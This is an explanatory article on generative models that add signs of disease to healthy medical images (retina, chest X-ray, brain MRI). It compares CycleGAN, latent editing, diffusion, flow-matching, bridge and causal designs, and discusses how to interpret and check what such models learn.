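# How generative models turn healthy medical images into diseased ones, and how to find out what they have learned

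## What a healthy-to-diseased image model is, and what understanding it would mean

A healthy-to-diseased model is a computer program that takes a medical image of a healthy person and returns the same image with signs of a disease added. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, built one for the eye. It takes a photograph of a healthy retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eyeball, and adds signs of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. These signs are small bleeds, tiny bulges in vessel walls (microaneurysms) and pale deposits. The result still looks like the same retina, with its blood vessels largely where they were. Nobody specified what these lesions look like or where they belong. The program learned a way of adding them from tens of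 thousands of photographs, and stores it in millions of numerical settings that nobody can simply read.

### Images, networks and latent representations

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each retinal photograph that Ilanchezian and colleagues cropped to 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The transformation is the function that takes the list for a healthy image and computes a new list of the same length for a diseased one. A single small lesion may change only a few dozen numbers, and which ones change depends on the rest of the picture, because vessels run differently in every eye.

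A generative model is a neural network that produces images resembling those in its training data. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with settings that training adjusts. Many generative models have an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called the latent representation, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an image. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) uses this design. Its program encodes an image x as z = enc(x), changes a separate input, such as disease status, to a new value s, and decodes the two together into the edited image, dec(z, s). The list z is meant to preserve whatever should stay the same. People can seldom say what its individual numbers mean, which is much of why these models are hard to understand.

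The retina program is instead a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, and it has no separate encoder. Ilanchezian and colleagues add noise to the healthy photograph until it is partly obscured, then have the model remove the noise. At each step, a second network pushes the image towards "diseased", while a penalty keeps it close to the original. One would look for a representation of disease in the partly cleaned images and in the activations, which are the numbers the model computes along the way.

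That second network is a classifier, which takes an image and returns a score for how strongly the image suggests disease. The usual measure of a classifier's quality is its AUC ("area under the curve"), which equals the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The diseased image scores higher in five of the six pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

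When one class is much more common than the other, accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is, in a way that AUC does not. Ilanchezian and colleagues report 92.4% accuracy for their main retinopathy classifier, but about nine in ten of their test photographs belong to the class they treat as normal, so always answering "normal" would score close to 90%. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates in the two classes, is 80.7%. Always answering "normal" would score 50% on that measure. This classifier guides the generator towards disease, so its weaknesses can appear in the generated images.

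### Counterfactual images and confounders

The edited retina is a counterfactual image, a picture of how the same subject might look if one thing, here disease status, were different. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that medical papers use the word "counterfactual" in two senses. In the looser sense, it means any edit that keeps the subject recognisable. In the strict, causal sense, the researcher first draws a diagram of what causes what, works out how changing one variable would affect the others, and then generates the image.

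The difference matters because of confounders, which are things that accompany the disease in the data without being part of it. If the diseased patients in a collection are older than the healthy ones, a network that makes patients look older also makes them look more like the diseased group. A pacemaker on a chest X-ray can likewise be a confounder for a model of heart disease.

When a model takes both disease status and age as inputs, the user can switch disease on and keep age at its original value, which Ibrahim and colleagues call deterministic conditioning. Under undirected conditioning, age shifts to whatever usually goes with the disease, so the diseased version of a 50-year-old may look 65. Under causal conditioning, only what the disease causes may change. Most healthy-to-diseased models have no causal diagram, and many have no age input to hold fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues warn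 that such edits can look realistic and still alter things that should have stayed the same.

### What people use these models for

Healthy-to-diseased models are most often used to explain classifiers. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) does this for a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The older kind of explanation is a coloured map of the regions that influenced the classifier's decision. But pneumonia appears mainly as cloudiness in the lung, and a map of locations shows little about a change in texture. A second X-ray, altered just enough to change the classifier's answer, shows the difference in texture directly.

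Another use is to enlarge training sets. The retina collection had 38,502 healthy photographs for training but only 242 of the most advanced stage of retinopathy. Synthetic diseased images could in principle fill such a gap, but Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a generator that has learned a biased correlation may pass it on to every classifier trained on its output.

Researchers also hope to model how a disease progresses. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest showing patients what good or poor control of their blood sugar might do to their own eyes, but they did not test this. Even if a classifier labels a generated image as diseased, that does not show that the image predicts how the patient's eye will change.

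The most ambitious use is to look for signs of disease that no doctor has described. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system that outperforms people at reading scans must represent something people do not yet know, and that they might learn it by studying the system. There are hints of this in the retina work, where some vessels came out straighter when the program removed disease from a photograph. Ilanchezian and colleagues think the program may have picked up vessel changes that go with retinopathy. In a study of diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, such a search produced a rule that people can state.

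### Why there is usually no right answer to compare with

The ideal training example would be two photographs of the same eye at the same moment, one with the disease and one without, but no patient can supply both. Images from before and after the onset of a disease do exist, but they are years apart, and the patient may have been treated or the camera replaced in between. Ilanchezian and colleagues describe one project, BioMedJourney, that trains on successive chest X-rays of the same person, but it also needs detailed medical reports. Mertes and colleagues mention that, because healthy breasts are roughly symmetrical, a patient's healthy breast can serve as a partial substitute for a healthy version of the diseased one, but few organs allow this.

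Researchers normally have a set of healthy images and a set of diseased images from different people. They can check whether the edited images would fit in with the diseased set, but not whether a particular patient would have looked like the edited image if they had the disease. More than one transformation may fit the two sets equally well.

Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the problem in part of their study by using coloured pictures of handwritten digits instead of medical images. They made the pictures themselves and set the relations between digit, stroke thickness, brightness, foreground colour and background colour. They trained twelve models, using four sets of relations and three ways of conditioning, and could score each model's edits against the known truth. They say that real medical data do not permit this.

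### Explaining a classifier and explaining a generator

A search for work on understanding these models mostly finds papers about explaining predictions. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviews about 409 brain-imaging studies that applied explanation methods, and describes medical imaging as a field that mostly explains individual predictions of finished models. The section on counterfactuals in the review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats image generators as tools for explaining X-ray classifiers. Such work uses generators without studying how they make their images.

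Mertes and colleagues show how explaining a classifier can differ from learning about a disease. A CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two sets of unmatched images, will learn what distinguishes healthy X-rays from pneumonia X-rays if trained on both. A perfect classifier would change its prediction for a translated image. But real classifiers make mistakes, and even a perfect one might ignore some of the differences, since several may carry the same information. The translated image therefore reflects how the two sets differ, but isn't a dependable guide to what the classifier uses. To address this, Mertes and colleagues add the classifier's decision to the training objective. This makes the images less suitable for learning about pneumonia, because they now also reflect whatever the classifier relies on, such as a hospital logo, which a faithful explanation of the classifier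 should include.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using a generator to explain a classifier because it explains "one black-box model using another". An edit may come from the classifier's decision boundary, from what the generator has learned about how images look, or from quirks of the optimisation, and the edited image does not show which. Their own method uses no generator. It finds the smallest set of pixels in a similar diseased image that is enough for the classifier to label it diseased, then shifts a patch of the healthy image step by step towards those pixel values until the classification changes. The result need not look like disease. An image in which a meaningless smudge makes the classifier answer "tumour" is useful to someone auditing the classifier, but worthless as a simulation of a tumour.

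The retina program shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the diffusion model, the classifier and the settings. When Ilanchezian and colleagues guided their diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. With a classifier trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to its input, clear microaneurysms and bleeds appeared. How sick the eye looked also depended partly on how strongly the researchers chose to penalize departures from the original image. A weak penalty gave large bright lesions and altered vessels, while a strong one gave a few small spots. The program never produced the bleeding into the eyeball that occurs in advanced disease. Ilanchezian and colleagues consider two possible causes, that the diffusion model could not produce such features or that the classifiers never used them, but the output alone is not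 enough to tell which is right.

### Three levels of understanding

Understanding the generator itself can mean knowing what it changes in the image, where the network represents the change, or how the network computes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks through their internal workings), orders the field's methods similarly, from what a model does, to where the relevant information is held, to how computation produces the behaviour. Understanding one level does not imply understanding the next, so each needs its own evidence.

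A claim about the visible change might be that the retina program adds lesions that specialists recognise as diabetic retinopathy. This can be tested by having people or instruments that do not depend on the model compare the images. Ilanchezian and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers to pick the generated image out of three. They picked correctly 36.3% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Five ophthalmologists then sorted real and generated images into healthy and diseased, and were right for 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. These results support the claim fairly well, but the sorting test had only 20 generated images, all of which had already fooled more than five participants in the earlier test. The results give much weaker support to the claim that the program changes nothing else, because nobody asked the ophthalmologists whether the eyes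 had also aged.

A claim about the representation might be that disease status lies along one direction in the latent representation, or in a few of the features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into separate parts) extracts. The usual first test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts disease status from the activations. The probe should work on new patients and among patients of the same age, since otherwise it may be detecting age rather than disease. Even then, as Barez and colleagues stress, a probe shows only that the information can be recovered from the activations. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations along that direction and checking whether lesions appear or disappear.

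Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to do such a search. A researcher can start from a known concept, such as a microaneurysm, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or start from the parts and ask what each one does. The choice matters to someone hoping to discover an unknown sign of disease, because a search that starts from known concepts has no label for the unknown one.

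A claim about the computation might be that a certain group of components takes in the position of the small vessels and places microaneurysms along them. To test it, researchers replace activations with those from a reference run, for instance one in which the eye stayed healthy, and measure what happens to the lesions. Barez and colleagues define three scores for a group of components S and a measured behaviour:

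- necessity = 1 − (the behaviour with S replaced ÷ the behaviour of the intact model)
- sufficiency = the behaviour with everything except S replaced ÷ the behaviour of the intact model
- specificity = the effect of replacing S on this behaviour ÷ the sum of its effects on this and other relevant behaviours

In an invented example, the intact model adds ten microaneurysms to an average eye. Replacing S leaves two, so necessity is 0.8. Replacing everything except S leaves six, so sufficiency is 0.6. If replacing S changes the apparent age of the eye just as strongly, and only these two behaviours are compared, specificity is 0.5 and S can hardly count as the part that draws microaneurysms. Barez and colleagues also recommend running the same tests on random groups of equal size. They warn that the circuits (connected groups of components) researchers have found so far typically account for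 only 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, partly because networks often have several routes to the same output.

Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. Comparing input and output images meets neither condition, and a probe meets only the first. Steering, which means changing an internal activation to see how the output changes, meets both, but they regard a successful intervention as much weaker evidence than an identified mechanism. One can make a disease more or less pronounced in the output without knowing how the network draws it. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Someone who met the predictive part of this test for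 the retina program could say, before running it, where the lesions would appear in an eye it had never processed.

Most of the methods in the survey by Barez and colleagues were developed around language models, and image generators have been studied less in this way. *Symmetry Matters* (2025), a paper on programs that generate three-dimensional shapes, notes this gap. It acknowledges that it borrows ideas from mechanistic work for its diagnostic tests but does not trace circuits or intervene on activations. It cites a case study that went further and traced a failure of a 3D diffusion model to a single internal activation by copying activations from one run into another. *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (2026) follows a generator of MRI scans step by step as anatomy emerges from noise. These intermediate images come from inside the process, but looking at them changes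 nothing in the network, so on their own they cannot show which computation produced a given structure.

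## Ways of training the transformation

The way developers train a healthy-to-diseased model determines where researchers should look for the disease inside it. In some models, the disease is represented by a single vector that researchers can inspect and compare with others, while in models with no part labelled "disease", they have to search the activations for it. Most published models follow one of four designs: translating between two unmatched sets of images, shifting a latent representation, regenerating an image from noise under a new label, or treating the image as one variable in a causal model.

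### Two generators and two discriminators

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN to turn horses into zebras and summer landscapes into winter ones without matched pairs. Mertes and colleagues adapted it for chest X-rays. A generator G turns healthy X-rays into pneumonia X-rays, and a second generator F does the reverse. Each generator is trained against a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real images from translated ones. D_Y tells real pneumonia X-rays apart from the output of G, and D_X tells real healthy X-rays apart from the output of F.

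The adversarial loss for G and D_Y is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = average of log D_Y(y) over diseased images y + average of log(1 − D_Y(G(x))) over healthy images x

where D_Y(y) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that y is real. Training adjusts D_Y to make the sum large and G to make it small. If D_Y gives real X-rays 0.9 and translated ones 0.2, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. Once the output of G scores 0.6, the sum falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

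Nothing in this loss ties the output to the patient. A large enough network could match healthy images to diseased ones in any shuffled order, so that one man's X-ray came back as another man's pneumonia, and the translated set would still look exactly like the diseased set. Training on this loss alone also often ended with every input producing the same output, a failure called mode collapse. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle consistency loss:

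L_cyc(G, F) = average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. The full objective is L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ·L_cyc(G, F), with λ = 10. Applying the cycle loss in only one direction was not enough to keep training stable. The cycle loss protects the anatomy only indirectly, because it requires F to recover the original, which G can make possible by hiding faint traces of the original in the translated image.

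Zhu and colleagues point out that G followed by F forms an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input, and that its intermediate representation is the translated image. This full-size image is the only representation the design defines. Inside G, two layers each halve the width and height, so a 256 by 256 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid of activations. Nine blocks of layers then transform this grid before G enlarges it again. Clear lung turns into cloudy lung somewhere in those blocks, but G has no disease input that a researcher could switch off or turn up. Researchers can probe any layer, though the design doesn't indicate which one to try.

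Mertes and colleagues trained on 6,195 normal and 4,208 pneumonia X-rays and added two terms to the objective. One, an identity loss, penalizes G for altering an image that already shows pneumonia. The other is the squared difference between the classifier's output for the edited image and full certainty of the opposite class. Their version changed the classifier's answer for 94.68% of the test images, compared with 37.75% for an ordinary CycleGAN. For normal X-rays edited to show pneumonia, the figures were 99.77% and 34.58%.

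This gap is weak evidence of which version draws pneumonia better, because the added term rewarded the generator for changing this classifier's output, and the classifier was wrong on about 8% of real X-rays.

Developers still use cycle-consistent networks. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, applies one to tuberculosis X-rays and brain tumour scans, and identifies the abnormality from the difference between the original and edited images. One known weakness matters especially in medicine because adversarial generators tend to produce circular blobs, which can pass for tumours or clots, as Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025) warn in *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging*.

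### Encode, shift, decode

The second design edits the latent representation directly:

x′ = G(E(x) + a·d)

E is the encoder, G the decoder, d the disease direction and a the strength of the edit. If E(x) = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 1.3), d = (1, 0, −0.5, 0) and a = 2, then G receives E(x) + ad = (2.2, −1.0, −0.5, 1.3). A real latent has hundreds of numbers or more. Setting a to 1 should give milder disease, and a negative a should make a diseased scan look healthier.

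An autoencoder learns E and G together by minimizing the difference between G(E(x)) and x. This training needs no disease labels. Researchers need them only to find d, for instance by subtracting the average latent of healthy scans from that of diseased ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also pushes the latents towards a bell-shaped distribution, so that points between the latents of training images decode into plausible images.

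StyleGAN, a generator trained against a discriminator, is the usual alternative. It converts random numbers into a "style" vector, typically of 512 numbers, which adjusts every layer that produces the image. StyleGAN has no encoder, so to edit a real scan, a researcher must either train one or search for the style vector whose image best matches the scan, and the match is never perfect.

Any detail the encoder drops is lost before the edit begins. The fair comparison for x′ is therefore the unedited reconstruction G(E(x)), because the difference between x′ and the original x mixes the disease with reconstruction errors. These errors can be large when the scans come from a new hospital. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, took an autoencoder trained on X-rays from Stanford and ran it on X-rays from the US National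 Institutes of Health (NIH). The reconstructions differed from the originals by 0.097 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. Further training of the autoencoder on NIH images reduced this to 0.047.

This is the easiest of the four designs to inspect. A researcher can measure how far each patient's latent lies along d, check whether d overlaps with a direction for age, and plot a classifier's score against a. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a method by Singla that builds the scale into the generator, so the user chooses the disease probability, between 0 and 1, that the classifier should assign to the edited image.

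But d is the same for every patient, and lesions must appear in different places in different bodies, so d cannot contain their positions. The decoder must derive the positions from the rest of the latent.

### Regenerating from noise under a new label

A conditional diffusion model takes the label "healthy" or "diseased" as an input. In *What is Healthy?*, Sanchez, Kascenas and colleagues (2022) trained one to remove tumours from brain scans. Swapping the labels makes the same procedure add disease.

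Each training step takes a scan x₀, random noise ε and a random time t, and mixes them:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As t grows, α_t falls from almost 1, where the mixture is nearly all image, to almost 0, where it is nearly all noise. The network ε_θ receives the mixture, the label c and the time t, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε‖², the squared error of that prediction. Training doesn't require matched pairs, because the developers know what noise they added. By learning to predict the noise, the network also learns which changes make a noisy image more probable.

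During training, Sanchez and colleagues randomly replace the label with a blank (written ∅), for instance 35% of the time. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes this method, which trains one network to predict the noise both with and without the label. Unlike the retina program, it doesn't need a separate classifier to push images towards disease.

Generation runs from noise to image. At each step, the model uses its noise prediction to estimate the finished image, written x̂₀, and then mixes a little less noise back in:

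x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √α_t

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_θ

These formulas involve no randomness, so one can also run them in reverse, from image to noise, and then run them forward to recover the original image almost exactly.

#### One chest X-ray, there and back

For example, a model might edit a healthy chest X-ray to add a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung that shows up white. The X-ray is 256 by 256 pixels, with values from −1 for black to 1 for white.

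1. The original X-ray is x₀, a list of 65,536 numbers.
2. The model runs the formulas from image to noise with the blank label. This gives x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, which looks like noise and has as many numbers as the X-ray. It still belongs to this patient, because running the formulas back with the blank label returns nearly the same X-ray.
3. Starting again from x_T, the model makes two noise predictions at each step: ε_c with the label "diseased" and ε_∅ with the blank label.
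4. It combines them into a guided prediction, ε̃ = w·ε_c + (1 − w)·ε_∅, where w is the guidance strength.
5. From ε̃ it computes x̂₀, its current estimate of the finished diseased X-ray, and then the slightly cleaner image for the next step.
6. The last step gives the edited X-ray, x̃₀. Subtracting x₀ from it gives a map of what changed.

At a step where α_t = 0.64, suppose a pixel near the bottom of the lung has the value 0.18 in x_t, a blank prediction of −0.50 and a "diseased" prediction of −0.55. With w = 0, the label has no effect, and the estimate x̂₀ for this pixel is (0.18 + 0.6 × 0.50) / 0.8 = 0.60. With w = 1, the model uses the "diseased" prediction unchanged, and the estimate is 0.64. With w = 3, the guided prediction is 3 × (−0.55) − 2 × (−0.50) = −0.65, and the estimate rises to 0.71. The pixel turns whiter, as it should where fluid collects, and the change builds up over many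 steps.

#### How much guidance, and where the disease is

*On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the same three cases: w = 0 ignores the label, w = 1 follows it, and a larger w pushes the image away from what the model would produce without a label. Sanchez and colleagues measured the effect of guidance by comparing the change map with tumour outlines drawn by experts. They used the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Their basic conditional model scored 20.0. Guidance raised this to 52.0, and feeding the label into every attention layer (a layer in which parts of the image exchange information) raised it to 74.3. A step that keeps pixel values from drifting to extremes brought it to 76.2.

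The model needed both healthy and diseased scans for training. A version trained on healthy scans alone scored only 33.1, though it might have been expected to redraw any tumour as healthy tissue.

The final score is less impressive than it sounds. Simply marking the brightest pixels gave 66.7, and an older kind of denoising network trained only on healthy scans gave 75.8. Sanchez and colleagues tuned w and the number of steps on 256 images with outlined tumours, and chose the cut-off for the change map using the test outlines, so they treat the score as an upper bound. Their "healthy" images were tumour-free slices from patients who had a tumour elsewhere. These slices probably come more often from the top and bottom of the brain, in which case the label gives some information about slice position as well as disease.

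Information about the disease is spread across several parts of this design. It enters as an encoding of the label, which is easy to read out but means little on its own. The guided prediction at each step is ε_∅ + w·(ε_c − ε_∅), so the difference ε_c − ε_∅ shows the label's effect. This difference has the same shape as the image, so a researcher can see where the label is changing the prediction at that step, but not how the network computed the change. Some information about the disease may also remain in x_T, because the model produced x_T with the blank label and the patient's state of health could not be stored anywhere else.

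Some models take a sentence instead of a label. Siddiqui and colleagues trained a text encoder and an image generator together on chest X-rays with one-word labels, then used written prompts to add or remove disease. They say that the model has absorbed "rules of biology", because it did not draw lung scars outside the chest even when prompted to. A model that had only learned where scars appear in its training images would pass the same test. Prompts also make the disease harder to isolate, because one prompt can specify severity, position and other findings at once.

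### Flow matching and diffusion bridges

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a direction of travel. Xing and colleagues use it on the latents of an autoencoder. Each training step takes the latent z₀ of a real X-ray and random noise z₁, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·z₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network v_θ must predict the velocity along that line, z₁ − z₀, and its loss is the average of ‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (z₁ − z₀)‖². If one number in the latent is 0.4 and the corresponding noise value is −1.0, then at t = 0.25 the network receives 0.05 and should output −1.4. Latents are paired with noise at random, so the network learns an average velocity, and the paths it produces usually bend. Adding the predicted velocities in small steps turns an X-ray into noise, and subtracting them turns noise into an X-ray.

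Xing and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a flow to diffusion for editing. A flow reaches pure noise at t = 1, whereas diffusion only approaches it, which leaves traces of the image in the noise. A flow also accumulates less error in going from image to noise and back. Working on latents loses any detail that the autoencoder drops.

A diffusion bridge does not go through pure noise at all. Lawry Aguila, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models*, built one for the diseased-to-healthy direction. It starts from the diseased brain scan x_T and ends at the healthy scan x₀, and the images in between are mixtures of the two with some noise:

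x_t = a_t·x_T + b_t·x₀ + c_t·ε

The weights depend on r_t = SNR_T / SNR_t, where SNR_t = α_t²/σ_t² is the signal-to-noise ratio at time t. Here α_t and σ_t are the factors by which an ordinary diffusion process would multiply the image and the noise, with no square root on α_t. The weights are a_t = (α_t/α_T)·r_t, b_t = α_t·(1 − r_t) and c_t² = σ_t²·(1 − r_t). The ratio r_t is 1 at t = T, where only the diseased scan remains, and close to 0 near t = 0, where only the healthy scan remains. Because the patient's own anatomy is present from the start, the model does not have to rebuild it from noise.

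The bridge needs matched pairs, which Lawry Aguila and colleagues made by adding artificial lesions to scans without large lesions. They took the lesion shapes from outlines of real strokes and used a simulation of fluid flow to vary and spread them. They tested the bridge on real strokes that were not in its training data. The maps of what it changed overlapped with expert outlines at a Dice score of 0.477 (1 is perfect overlap), against 0.261 for the best of three other methods. It also wrongly marked healthy tissue at a rate of 0.0026, against 0.0100 for that method. In a second test, they checked whether software still found the same brain structures after the artificial lesions were removed. The bridge did best on most structures, though often narrowly.

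These results do not carry over to the healthy-to-diseased direction. A bridge trained in that direction on the same pairs would learn to imitate the lesion simulator, so studying it would reveal what the simulator's developers had already put in. A stroke could also occur in many different places in the same healthy brain, whereas the range of healthy tissue that could plausibly replace a given lesion is narrower.

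### Causal image models

The fourth design treats the image as one variable among several, such as age, sex and disease. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) sets out the general form. Each variable has a mechanism, a function that computes it from its direct causes and from a noise term of its own, and the noise terms are independent of each other. For an image this reads x = f(u, causes), where u stands for everything about the picture that the listed causes do not determine. Changing the disease then takes three steps:

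1. Abduction: infer u from the patient's actual image and actual values.
2. Action: set the disease variable to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute the image, and anything else the disease affects, with the same u.

f can be any invertible generator. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) uses a diffusion model, but demonstrates it only with two variables and tests it on handwritten digits.

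#### RadCF

RadCF, the chest X-ray model of Xing and colleagues, combines the three causal steps with latent flow matching. Its causes are age, sex, effusion and view. The view is PA if the X-ray beam passed from back to front, usually with the patient standing, and AP if it passed from front to back, often with the patient lying down. To infer u, RadCF encodes the X-ray and runs the flow to noise, conditioned on the patient's true values for these causes. Sanchez and colleagues used a blank label at this step. RadCF then switches effusion on, runs the flow back from the same u and decodes the result.

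RadCF represents each variable as a learned vector and adds these vectors to the signal that encodes the current time step. The difference between the vectors for "effusion" and "no effusion" is the closest thing in RadCF to a disease direction, but it is part of the network's control signals and is the same for every patient and every step. The network has to turn this difference into fluid at the right place in each chest.

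Xing and colleagues pretrained the generator on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection and adapted it to 100,000 from the NIH, keeping 12,104 for testing. Adaptation trains 24 million parameters added to the flow network, compared with 766 million when training that network from scratch. It usually also trains the autoencoder's 84 million parameters. They also adapted the generator to 11,636 X-rays from a Brazilian hospital, this time adding a variable for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

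How much the pretraining helps depends on the variable. With only 5% of the NIH data, the adapted model changed the view in 99.3% of cases, against 68.4% for a model trained from scratch. For effusion, the adapted model succeeded in 57.4% of cases and the model trained from scratch in 52.3%. With all the data, the model trained from scratch did better on effusion, at 63.3% against 56.1%.

Xing and colleagues also compared RadCF with three other generators, using separate classifiers to judge the edited X-rays. These are the results for edits that change effusion:

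| Generator | Effusion changed | Sex preserved | Age error (years) | Difference after editing there and back (LPIPS) | Distance from real X-rays as a set (KID × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | 99.1% | 77.1% | 14.7 | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Latent diffusion | 33.8% | 97.7% | 5.6 | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Flow on pixels | 49.7% | 97.7% | 5.8 | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 5.8 | 0.039 | 0.83 |

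The hierarchical VAE, an autoencoder with latents at several levels of detail, changed effusion almost every time, but it had extra training against classifiers, much like the generator of Mertes and colleagues. It also altered apparent sex in nearly a quarter of cases and made the X-rays look much less real. RadCF's age error is only slightly larger than that of the age estimator, which is off by about 5 years on real X-rays. A third of RadCF's effusion edits still failed, and that figure depends on which classifier scores them. With six other classifiers, the success rate on the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

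The causal recipe works only if u is free of disease information. Xing and colleagues tested this with linear probes. The AUC for predicting effusion from u was 0.571 (chance is 0.5) for a version of RadCF with a fixed autoencoder, 0.636 for a flow with no disease input and 0.833 for the flow on pixels. Giving the model a disease input therefore seems to remove most of the readily available disease information from u. However, a probe could still recover the view from u with an AUC of 0.967, and a more flexible probe might recover more information about effusion.

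A model that follows a causal diagram may change more than the disease when it edits an X-ray. In one experiment, Xing and colleagues assumed that effusion makes patients less mobile, so that staff more often X-ray them lying down. Switching effusion on or off therefore also changed the view in 307 of 1,500 X-rays. For those 307, the edits changed effusion equally often whether the view followed the diagram or stayed fixed. Keeping the view fixed is better for learning what the fluid itself looks like, because otherwise the difference between the images includes the patient's position.

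Xing and colleagues also used the edits to check classifiers for bias. They trained effusion classifiers on datasets in which the view predicted the diagnosis increasingly well. As this bias grew, the share of diagnoses that flipped when RadCF changed only the view rose from 11% to 47%, while the classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. These results do not show that RadCF produces the X-ray a particular patient would have had. That would require, among other things, that no unrecorded factor influences both the disease and the image, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that images and labels alone cannot confirm this.

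### The choices side by side

| Design | Data needed | What preserves the patient's anatomy | Latent representation: size and location | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Healthy and diseased sets, unmatched | Cycle loss, sometimes an identity loss | No dedicated latent; the translated image and the activations inside G | Mode collapse, false blobs, hidden traces of the original |
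| Encode, shift, decode | Any scans for the autoencoder, labelled ones to find d | Accuracy of the reconstruction | Often a few hundred numbers between encoder and decoder; disease is d | Lost detail; d also changes age or other confounders |
| Conditional diffusion | Labelled scans of both classes | Reversible path to noise, moderate w | As many numbers as the image, at the noise end; disease enters with the label at every step | Disease too faint at low w, unwanted changes at high w |
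| Latent flow matching | Labelled scans of both classes; pretraining can reduce the number | Reversible path to noise, accuracy of the autoencoder | Compressed latent and noise of equal size; disease enters with the label at every step | Edit fails to appear; autoencoder loses detail |
| Diffusion bridge | Matched pairs, in practice with simulated lesions | Starts from the patient's own scan | No separate code; the partly converted scans | Reproduces the simulator's idea of the disease |
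| Causal image model | Labels for every listed variable, and a causal diagram | Reuse of the patient's own u | Noise u plus a short list of named variables, one of them the disease | Unrecorded confounders; u still contains disease information |

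## Checking whether the training data determine the transformation

Before interpreting what a healthy-to-diseased model has learned, researchers need to know whether the same training could equally well have produced a different transformation. If so, a careful study of one network may reveal an accident of its training rather than anything about the disease. This can happen because unmatched scans don't show which diseased image corresponds to which healthy person.

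A transformation is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one candidate. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, formally require every solution that minimizes the training objective to equal the true transformation, except perhaps on a set of images with probability zero. Identifiability is a property of the objective, so training for longer cannot make a transformation identifiable.

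### Two maps that fit equally well

Suppose each scan is a single number, such as the brightness of the lower lung on a standard scale. Healthy values follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and diseased values follow N(2,1). Here are two candidate transformations:

- the shift, T(x) = x + 2
- the flip, T(x) = 2 − x

The shift and the flip both turn the healthy bell curve into exactly the diseased one. The shift moves the curve by 2. The flip mirrors it around 0, which changes nothing because the curve is symmetric, and then moves it by 2. No discriminator could tell either map's outputs from real diseased data. Both maps are also invertible, by y − 2 and 2 − y respectively, so the cycle loss is zero when these inverses are the return maps.

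The shift and the flip give different results for individual patients. The shift moves a healthy patient from 1 to 3, while the flip leaves that patient at 1. A doctor would regard the two changes as different diseases, because the shift brightens every lung by the same amount, whereas the flip brightens dark lungs the most and darkens any lung that started above 1.

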